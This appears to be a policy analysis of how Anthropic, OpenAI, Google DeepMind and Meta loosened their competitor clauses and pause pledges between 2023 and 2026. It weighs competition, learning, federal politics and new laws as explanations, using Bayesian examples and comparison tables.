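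*Competition.* A government may prefer strict rules but abandon them when a rival's looser ones start to attract investment. Simmons and colleagues describe how strict regulation can survive for a long time while every country keeps to it, then become unstable once one country loosens its rules. They criticise studies that measure competition by how open an economy is to world markets. A better test is whether a country responds to changes by the particular countries it competes with.

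The same criticism applies to attributing every loosening to "the AI race". If competition spread a loosening from one company to another, the second company should have been competing for the same customers, and the loosened clause should have affected how quickly or cheaply it could release a model. Dropping a yearly safety drill would save little time, so competition explains that change less convincingly than it explains a weaker release rule. A competitor clause builds a response to competition into the framework by letting a developer lower its safeguards if a rival's comparable model has weaker ones. The developer could then match the rival's safeguards without rewriting the framework.

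A general rise in competition is a common shock, while a response to a particular rival's new rule belongs in the R term. One study in the collection, by Duane Swank, looked at how corporate tax changes spread after the United States reformed its system in 1986. Countries with similar, lightly coordinated market economies followed most closely, which Swank attributed to competition for investment. The coordinated economies of northern Europe were less affected. So the effect of the same initial event depends on how directly each country competes with the one that moved first.

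*Learning.* When governments learn from one another, a policy should succeed somewhere before it spreads. It is hard to tell whether a safety framework has succeeded, because a year without a catastrophe is consistent with good rules, weak models or luck. A company that watches a rival weaken its rules without suffering harm may therefore draw the wrong lesson. Simmons and colleagues emphasise that learning does not guarantee that people will reach the truth. A whole group can adopt a bad policy if everyone follows a few leaders and disregards their own information.

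People can also learn selectively. In another study from the collection, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang examined cuts to public employment in wealthy countries. Governments acted on evidence that cuts had helped other economies but largely ignored evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. The economic thinking of the time influenced which evidence they took seriously. An AI company under commercial pressure could likewise notice every drawback of its pause pledge and overlook the benefits. Its account of what it had learned might be sincere, but pressure would still be part of the explanation.

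*Imitation.* Governments may also copy a policy because of who adopted it, with little attention to its effects. Simmons and colleagues cite research finding that many countries ratified international treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but only developed ones went on to increase welfare spending. A developer could likewise publish a framework that resembles a respected rival's without having the staff to carry it out.

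*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden 2008) explains the difference between learning and imitation with two examples from childhood. A child who sees someone burn a hand on a stove and then avoids the stove has learned from the action, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating the person.

"The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion" (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tests whether learning, competition, imitation and coercion affected the spread of smoking restrictions among the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. It measures learning by the share of a state's population already living under similar local laws. For competition, it compares a city's population with that of nearby cities that lacked the restriction and might attract its customers. For imitation, it checks whether the nearest bigger city had adopted the restriction.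 For coercion, it uses state laws, including those that prevented cities from passing their own.

When Shipan and Volden tested imitation alone, they found that a city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest bigger neighbour already had one. The estimated effect fell by more than half once they included the other channels, because much of the apparent imitation had been learning from other cities, including the bigger neighbour. The estimated effect of learning fell by only about a fifth when they did the same for it. An analyst who tests a single explanation for AI companies' policy changes could easily make a similar mistake, and would have far fewer cases to help detect it.

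Shipan and Volden also expected the effect of imitation to fade quickly, because a city that wants to look like its neighbour has little reason to wait. They expected longer-lasting effects from learning, which draws on evidence about a policy's effects, and from competition, which involves the threat of losing business. When they used the circumstances of two years earlier to predict adoptions, the effect of imitation fell by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. For AI companies, this suggests that a clause copied within weeks is more likely to be imitation than one adopted a year later citing results.

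The comparison with smoking laws has limits. Shipan and Volden could not observe directly what cities had learned, so they measured the cities' opportunity to learn. They considered this reasonable because cities had rarely repealed the restrictions and public-health studies had found them effective. They acknowledge that the measure would be harder to interpret for policies without clear evidence of success. Safety frameworks lack such evidence.

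Organisations can also grow alike without copying a particular rival. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) argues that organisations in an established field become more similar even as each tries to improve itself. It attributes this to political influence and the need for legitimacy, to standard responses to uncertainty, and to the influence of professions. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts how Powell saw colourfully dressed students hurry into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in sober business clothes. The students were following a shared idea of what an employer expected, not the lead of any one student.

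AI companies hire from the same small group of safety researchers, who attend the same conferences and move between companies. If those researchers come to believe that a certain kind of threshold is unworkable, several companies may drop it at around the same time. Someone coding the policy changes would find similar wording and dates and might suspect imitation or shared pressure, but the better explanation could be shared learning or a change in professional fashion.

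### How much joint loosening should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows how much an observer's conclusion depends on the explanations they consider. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose all four companies loosen the same kind of clause within a few months, and that the probability of this is 0.6 under shared pressure and 0.15 if each company is learning separately from its own experience. The 0.15 is fairly generous, because if the companies decided independently, each would need about a 62% chance of loosening for all four to do so 15% of the time.

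An observer who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely would now calculate:

P(shared pressure | joint loosening) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 80%

That looks like strong support for shared pressure, but the calculation omits shared learning. Suppose joint loosening has probability 0.5 under shared learning, and the observer starts by giving each of the three explanations a probability of one third. The equal starting probabilities cancel out:

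P(shared pressure | joint loosening) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15 + 0.5) = 48%

Shared learning now has a probability of 40% and separate learning 12%, although the companies' behaviour is the same in both calculations. Joint loosening is still good evidence of a shared cause, since the two shared explanations together account for 88%. But joint loosening does very little to distinguish between those two, because it is only 1.2 times as likely under shared pressure as under shared learning.

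The result also depends on the starting probabilities and on which explanations are included. If shared learning starts out half as likely as each of the other explanations, the probability of shared pressure is 60%. Adding imitation as a fourth explanation would lower that probability to 34%, assuming that all four start out equally likely and that joint loosening has a probability of 0.5 under imitation.

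To tell the explanations apart, the observer needs evidence that is more likely under some than others. In the version with three explanations, suppose the observer searches for public research from the previous year that cast doubt on the old clause. Evidence that persuaded four companies would probably have left a public trace, so the assumed chance of finding nothing is only 0.2 under shared learning, compared with 0.7 under shared pressure or separate learning. If the search finds nothing, the probability of shared pressure rises from 48% to 67%. If it finds such research, the probability of shared pressure falls to 29% and that of shared learning rises to 64%.

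## How the four companies loosened competitor clauses and pause pledges

Competitor clauses and pause pledges are a good place to look for companies loosening their policies together, because all four have written some version of both. A competitor clause can weaken a pledge to pause until required safeguards are ready, because a company allowed to lower those safeguards in response to a rival can also declare them ready sooner. Researchers could therefore miss a loosening if they track only one of the two, or count it twice if they track both.

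### Competitor clauses from 2023 to 2025

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), traces how these clauses developed. Anthropic wrote the first in September 2023, and it was narrow. The company could loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it, and only in consultation with governments.

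In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this exception with one that covered ordinary competition. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest in persuading the US government to regulate.

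Anthropic did little to draw attention to this change. According to GovAI, the clause was in a footnote. The change log in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eleven notable changes from October 2024, but not the broader clause. The same entry describes Anthropic as "maintaining" its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had no competitor clause. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025, which counts as a tightening, but kept a provision that lets it lower its recommended protection against theft if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. It also kept the underlying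 argument that some measures do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, instead used a "uniquely enable" test, under which a model reached the critical level only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". The test can have an effect similar to lowering safeguards, though it doesn't mention doing so. If a rival has already released a model that would serve an attacker equally well, Meta's model may fall below the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. The test was in Meta's first framework, so it did not loosen anything Meta had previously published.

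OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and attached the most conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

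As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six frameworks out of thirteen that explicitly or implicitly compared risk with competitors' models. The six were those of the four companies compared here, plus Microsoft's and Amazon's. This count depends on a broad definition. Amazon, for instance, asks whether its model helps an attacker more than "existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include rival models. Of the four companies, Anthropic and OpenAI clearly had a competitor clause in the strict sense, Google DeepMind had one for security, and Meta had a threshold that could produce the same result.

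### The argument for the clauses and its weaknesses

Only Anthropic and OpenAI defended their clauses in any detail. Both argued that when a similarly capable model is available with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on their own models do less to reduce the total risk. Williams and colleagues find this intuitive, since a company has little reason to adopt safeguards that leave the world no safer. They suspect that companies also worry about losing ground to competitors, although no company gives that reason in its framework.

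Risk comparisons like this are called marginal risk assessments because they measure how much risk a model adds to a baseline. The baseline could be a world without AI or the company's own previous model, but using a competitor's model is unusual. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths. They also identify three things a company would have to establish to use its competitor clause responsibly.

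*The rival's model has passed the threshold.* Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A company judging a rival's model may have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. If it overestimates the rival's model, it may wrongly conclude that it can lower its own safeguards.

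It is hard to verify that a rival's safeguards are weaker, because developers keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider can't detect all of them by using the model. Different techniques can also provide equal protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

*Lower safeguards would not raise the total risk.* For misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because the two models may have complementary strengths. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. The argument is weaker still for loss of control. If each model independently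 has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two models and nearly 5% with five.

The case for a competitor clause is therefore most plausible for risks where a determined attacker would use whichever model is least protected, and much less plausible where every additional model is a separate source of danger. OpenAI's clause covers all three of the areas the company tracks, including AI self-improvement, which it monitors partly because of the risk of losing control of an AI system.

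Williams and colleagues warn that even with accurate comparisons, the least responsible developer could set the standard for everyone, or a series of small increases in risk could add up unnoticed. They also raise the possibility of legal liability. A company that recognised a danger, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor would find it hard to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

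### What the companies promised about pausing

The table compares each company's first pause pledge with what replaced it. The wording for Google DeepMind and Meta and OpenAI's 2023 text come from the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | First promise | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: "pause the scaling" or delay deployment if safety procedures fall behind | 2026: delay highly capable models under certain conditions that depend on competitors |
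| OpenAI | 2023: deploy only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards | 2025: "halt further development" of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: "would put on hold further deployment or development" | February 2025: a response plan that "may involve" a hold; September 2025: no such wording |
| Meta | 2025: "Stop" at the critical level and "Do not release" at the high level | 2026: "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

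### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic explained removing its pledge more fully than the other companies explained their changes. GovAI quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as calling the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in the new version.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It loosened its commitments for future models. Under the old policy, for example, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had committed to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It now recommends that the whole industry make a similar argument, at a higher threshold, but doesn't promise to make one itself. It also recommends security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, but no longer commits to that level unilaterally.

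In an appendix, Anthropic describes three situations in which the behaviour of competitors would affect its own:

- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control and will delay development and deployment until it has one. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
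- *All competitors at the frontier are careful.* Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay if necessary.
- *One competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but will not necessarily delay.

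A model is "highly capable" if it could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams. In practice, Anthropic looks for the doubled rate of AI progress described earlier. The two promises to delay therefore don't apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but doesn't meet this standard. GovAI also finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

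The appendix includes no promise to delay if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. One careless competitor at the frontier would be enough to create this situation, because the second promise requires strong evidence about every frontier competitor.

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if other developers did not have them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The table shows what this means for a highly capable model when Anthropic does not yet have adequate safeguards.

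| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No competitor is close | Pause | Delay |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | May lower its requirements | No promise to delay |
| Too little to tell | Pause | Best judgement, with no clear duty to delay |

The last row is the most important difference. The two versions would often require similar behaviour if Anthropic always knew what its rivals were doing, but Williams and colleagues give good reasons to think it often won't, and Anthropic expects to lack the necessary information in many cases. The old pause pledge stayed in force when Anthropic was uncertain about competitors, whereas under the new policy Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence that its competitors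 are careful.

Anthropic's main stated reason is the collective action problem described earlier, in which a careful developer that pauses alone leaves the field to careless ones. This reason concerns competition but does not refer to any particular event. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen, so an observer who searches the weeks before February 2026 for a rival's action that forced the change may find nothing. The company could have been responding to pressure it expected.

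GovAI reports a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The company may have learned this from running the policy, although anyone could have predicted it in 2023. Karnofsky's account of how much work the ASL-3 protections required is better evidence of learning, because Anthropic could only have discovered the full amount by building them. In the new version, Anthropic also calls its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". If so, that is a reason to describe future safeguards more flexibly, but it does not explain why the company stopped promising to wait for them.

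*Defenders and critics.* Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund co-wrote the brief that criticised competitor clauses, and later wrote GovAI's analysis of version 3.0. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the pause pledge, but came to see it more positively. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the pledge and use its footnote to avoid pausing, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own contribution to risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge openly and offer other measures in return, which they preferred.

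Those measures include risk reports published every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic also made it harder to use competitors as a justification for proceeding. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The old competitor clause, as Williams and colleagues quote it, included no such requirement. Version 3.0 also made this justification necessary less often.

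According to GovAI, some critics complained that Anthropic had made its old pledge sound more binding than it was, while others argued that the pledge had been stronger than the company later suggested. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted companies to honour their pledges as red lines whatever their competitors did, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. GovAI already thought a pause unlikely, so it considered dropping the pledge a smaller loss than many critics did. But it accepted that the pledge had value even if Anthropic never paused, because breaking it would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, which a report that admits to an unacceptable risk and then justifies deployment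 is unlikely to be. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic should do more to promote regulation, since its own argument implies that voluntary restraint by one company won't work.

### Did all four companies retreat?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that all four companies had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally, and that reviewers had called this a "moving goalpost". The institute's evidence, which is in the grading sheets it gave its panel, is much stronger for some companies than for others.

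The claim is well supported for Anthropic. The company removed its pause pledge, acknowledged doing so and replaced it with narrower conditions. However, the pledge had not been fully unilateral since at least October 2024, when Anthropic broadened its competitor clause.

The claim is also strong for Google DeepMind, especially on development. The company first said that it "would" put work on hold, then that a response plan "may" involve this, and later removed the statement. But the Future of Life Institute goes too far when it describes the latest versions as having no commitments of this kind. It reports elsewhere in the same sheets that Google DeepMind deploys a model externally only after the appropriate internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable, which is still a condition for release, even if the company judges it for itself. The institute also quotes only a few words from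 each version, so qualifications in the surrounding sentences could make the change smaller than it looks.

*Meta.* Meta clearly loosened its policy by changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the institute describes the old wording as the company's only hard commitment to halt. The practical value of that commitment is uncertain because the critical level applied only to a model that was essential to a catastrophe, so an equivalent release by a competitor could have removed the duty to stop. According to the grading sheets, Meta's new framework also counts a model as critical if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which is a lower bar than being essential to one. Meta seems to have made the critical level easier to reach while weakening the response it requires.

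*OpenAI.* The evidence of loosening is weakest for OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute contrasts the company's 2023 limit on deployment with its 2025 rule on halting development, but these cover different decisions. The 2023 framework had a separate development rule, under which OpenAI could continue only with models that scored High or below after safeguards. The 2025 rule applied to Critical models in all three tracked areas. OpenAI could end a halt under either rule with good enough safeguards, though the 2025 rule lets the company define what is good enough. OpenAI loosened its rule on halting development very little.

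The competitor clause did more to weaken OpenAI's pledge. Because it covers Critical abilities, a careless release by a rival could lower the standard OpenAI must meet before it resumes development. The institute also cites this provision, so its claim about OpenAI is defensible. However, counting the new competitor clause and the weaker pause pledge as separate loosenings would count one decision twice.

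The institute also concludes that the four leaders weakened their pledges, partly by making them conditional on competitors. Its own sheets support this for Anthropic and OpenAI, but the wording it quotes from Google DeepMind and Meta on pausing does not mention competitors. All four pledges became weaker, but a common reason appears in the texts of only two.

### How close together the changes were

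The table places both series on one timeline.

| Date | Competitor clauses | Pause pledges |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its exception | The broader exception also weakens Anthropic's pledge |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind adds a clause; Meta publishes its "uniquely enable" test | Google DeepMind changes "would" to "may" |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause | The clause also weakens OpenAI's pledge |
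| September 2025 | Google DeepMind removes one line and keeps its security provision | Google DeepMind drops the wording on holds |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes its promises to delay depend on competitors | Anthropic removes its pledge |
| April 2026 | – | Meta replaces "Stop" |

The competitor clauses appeared close together, with exactly six months between Anthropic's and OpenAI's. This fits a common shock, but six months was also long enough for OpenAI to imitate Anthropic. OpenAI had read Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which it cites in a footnote. Both clauses let the company lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without similar ones. Their wording and conditions differ, so OpenAI did not simply copy the text. It could have borrowed the idea or reached it independently.

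Meta's test was new, so there were only three loosenings in six months. Two of the four texts appeared in February 2025, when companies that had signed the Seoul commitments were due to publish their frameworks, so their dates partly reflect that deadline.

The pause pledges changed over a much longer period. Google DeepMind first softened its pledge in February 2025, and Meta changed its own fourteen months later, in April 2026. The period is eighteen months if it starts with Anthropic's broader exception. Slowly growing pressure could explain that spread better than a single sudden event, particularly if it affected some companies earlier than others. The changes could also have been spread out because each retreat made the next one easier to defend.

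Meta's change is the best candidate for this kind of influence, because it came about six weeks after Anthropic's, and GovAI had warned in between that others might follow. But Meta's new framework runs to about forty pages and adds detailed sections on loss of control, so the company had probably begun drafting it before Anthropic published version 3.0. Google DeepMind's loosening can't have been a response to version 3.0, because the company had dropped its wording on holds five months earlier.

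By the middle of 2026, the companies had also taken similar public positions on pausing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. Each attached heavy conditions, requiring well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together under identical, verifiable terms, and none offered to go first. This suggests that the companies shared a view about pausing alone, although it doesn't show whether they reached it through pressure, argument or convenience.

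### How a loosening could spread without a shared shock

A competitor clause makes one company's safeguards depend on another's. Suppose four companies protect similar models equally well, at 10 on some scale, and one drops to 4 because of a funding crisis of its own. A competitor with a clause like Anthropic's 2024 version could then also drop to 4, and OpenAI could drop to just above 4, if their other conditions were met. Safeguards would fall across the industry within a short time, although only one company had the original problem. An observer might easily conclude that a price war or a change of government had affected them all.

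A mistake could start the same process. Suppose two companies both have safeguards at 10, but each underestimates the other's by 2. The first lowers its own to 8 to match its estimate of the second's. The second now believes the first is at 6 and lowers its own to match. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would slow this spiral but not prevent it, because OpenAI would still be underestimating its rival's safeguards. Its promise to announce any adjustment would help more, since the other company could correct the mistake.

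This kind of spread might not appear in a record of policy revisions, because a company can use its competitor clause without changing the text. Tightening could also spread from one company to another, because Anthropic promises in version 3.0 to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable.

Neither of GovAI's two publications reports a company invoking its clause, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. This evidence is limited and doesn't cover the rest of 2026. Outsiders would have a reasonable chance of finding out if OpenAI used its clause, because the company must publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Anthropic must discuss its competitors in a published risk report if it relies on them to justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high. The provisions that Williams and colleagues quote from Google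 DeepMind and Meta include no comparable duty. Meta could decide that a model was not unique, and therefore not critical, without describing this as a response to a competitor.

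## Which shared cause: competition, politics, law or the calendar

All four companies weakened their pause pledges between October 2024 and April 2026, if OpenAI's competitor clause counts as a weakening. During that period, AI prices fell steeply, the United States changed presidents, California and the European Union introduced new rules, and a deadline for publishing safety frameworks passed. Any of these could have led several companies to revise their rules at about the same time, so the dates alone can't identify the cause. But the four possible causes should differ in their other effects.

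| Candidate | Main dates | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Continuous, with large price cuts in July and September 2026 | Looser rules on testing and release, mostly at companies that live from selling AI |
| US federal politics | New president in January 2025; Pentagon dispute in February 2026; limits on new models in June 2026; White House accord in September 2026 | Changes that officials wanted, mostly at companies that need federal contracts or approval |
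| Law | EU duties from August 2025; California's from January 2026; New York's from January 2027 | New duties, in the law's own terms, at the companies it covers |
| Calendar | Paris summit in February 2025; yearly reviews | Revisions on schedule, in either direction |

### Competition

A slow release can cost an AI developer a lot of money. Hürriyet Daily News reported in November 2026 that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google had remained the top model for long. It cited a calculation by the investment research firm Morningstar that the price of processing the same amount of text at the same level of performance had fallen from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. A company that released nothing for six months would have no models that new to sell, although some customers would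 presumably keep paying for the older ones.

Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less restrained rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The company evidently thinks caution might put it at a disadvantage. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because investors may sue over the ones they leave out. The warning doesn't show that Anthropic changed any rule because of competition.

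Competition is hard to test as a cause because it never stopped. A price decline spread over two years can't explain why Google DeepMind softened its pledge in February 2025 and not the following summer. Some of the sharpest pressure also came too late to explain the changes. All four pledges were already weaker by April 2026, before OpenAI cut the price of one of its leading models by a factor of five in July and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. That autumn, Anthropic announced new restrictions on itself and OpenAI was rewriting its framework after the summer's incidents. If stronger competition always produced looser rules, the rules should have loosened in those months, though a serious enough incident could have outweighed the pressure.

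The order of the changes only partly fits competition as the shared cause. Anthropic, which depends on AI sales, was the first of the four to write a competitor clause covering ordinary competition. But Google DeepMind, which can draw on Google's advertising revenue, weakened its pause pledge before OpenAI added a competitor clause.

Competition can also make companies more careful. Amodei argues that it can produce a "Race to the Top", because companies compete for staff as well as customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is defending his own company's strategy, and he accepts that a race to the bottom is also real. Still, if he is partly right, competition can't be ruled out as the cause when several companies tighten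 their rules together.

### US federal politics

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and his administration favoured light regulation of AI. Later that year, some members of Congress tried to block most state AI laws for ten years but failed, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) recounts. Google DeepMind softened its pledge fifteen days after the inauguration, and OpenAI published its looser framework within three months. Companies had known the election result since November, so they had more than those fifteen days to redraft their policies.

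The new administration can't explain the first change in the series. Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors on 15 October 2024, three weeks before the election. The company might have expected Trump to win, but the polls were close, and a company wanting to please a new government would probably have waited for the result.

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Despite the timing, the content of the change suggests that Anthropic was not giving way to the Pentagon. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to change its usage policy, which governs what customers may do with its models, and Anthropic refused two days later. The pause pledge was in a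 different document, and dropping it did nothing to meet his demand.

Federal pressure also sometimes favoured tighter restrictions. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026, and the government restricted it within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The Future of Life Institute adds that the Commerce Department cited national security, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Because federal pressure varied in direction, an observer should code each government action separately, with its own date and direction, rather than treat "federal politics" as one shock.

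The influence of the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, should be easier to test. According to Amodei, the accord recommends steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to using them before the accord, so the accord didn't cause that commitment. If Google DeepMind and Meta now add similar provisions to their frameworks, federal influence and imitation of Anthropic would both be plausible explanations.

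### Law

Laws are easier to trace than competition or politics because companies often copy their terms. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to review their published frameworks at least once a year, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

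#### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how it meets these requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework serves as its official framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework required under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in force and covers OpenAI's own approach and practices that go beyond the law. The table compares the two.

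| Subject | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | One of four risk categories |
| Loss of control | Mostly research categories | One of four risk categories, with three tiers |
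| Levels of ability | High and Critical | Tiers 1 to 3 |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its own | No provision |
| Changes to the text | Review at least once a year | Assessment every 12 months; material changes explained publicly within 30 days |

Much of the new content comes directly from the law. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It also refers to a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, and OpenAI repeats that list in its definition of loss of control. The four risk categories are those that signatories of the EU Code must assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

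OpenAI changed its thresholds much less. Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats the Critical one. OpenAI seems to have restated its existing rules in a form regulators could use.

Manipulation is the most revealing case. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Thirteen months later, an official OpenAI framework covered manipulation, a closely related risk, but the company's view had hardly changed. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no detailed tiers for it, and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. If OpenAI had learned that manipulation was more dangerous than it thought, it would probably have explained what it had found and set a threshold. A company could be expected to write something much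 like this if a regulator required it to cover the subject.

The new framework is a tightening, since it adds duties and removes none, even though the text of the Preparedness Framework did not change.

Law can also produce a change that looks like learning from a company's own model. The EU Code, in a passage quoted by METR, requires at least one risk tier "that has not been reached by the model". In August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI confirmed this in September in *Path to Astra*. The top cyber tier in the new framework closely matches that threshold, so the Code, read literally, would now require OpenAI to add a fourth tier. If OpenAI adds one, an observer might think it did so because of what it learned from Astra,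 even though the law would have required the new tier anyway.

#### Similar documents at other companies

Anthropic published its own compliance framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the Californian law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first major developer to publish one. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept its voluntary policy as a separate document. OpenAI's framework came almost five months after the Californian deadline but about nine weeks before EU enforcement began, so it fits the European date better. OpenAI must have relied on another document, presumably the Preparedness Framework, to satisfy the Californian law in the meantime.

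Google DeepMind and Meta revised their main frameworks in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute links the wider pattern to the law. It reports that these four companies and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached.

Some of the shared tightening came earlier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication during 2025. Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which covers manipulation and misalignment, on 22 September, seven weeks after the EU duties began and a week before California's governor signed SB 53. This timing makes European law a more likely cause of that revision than Californian law, although the Californian bill was already public and close to passing.

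Lawmakers borrowed from companies, so similar wording doesn't always mean that a company copied the law. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the idea of a safety framework spread from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then into California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic likewise described SB 53 as formalising what responsible developers already did. The strongest evidence of legal influence is therefore a term that appeared in the law before any company used it, such as the figure of 50 deaths.

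#### Whether law could loosen a framework

A law that makes companies follow their published frameworks could discourage ambitious promises. Before 2026, a developer that broke its pause pledge risked embarrassment. If the same pledge appeared in the framework it publishes under California law, breaking it could also lead to a penalty. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to delete the pledge or move it to a voluntary document.

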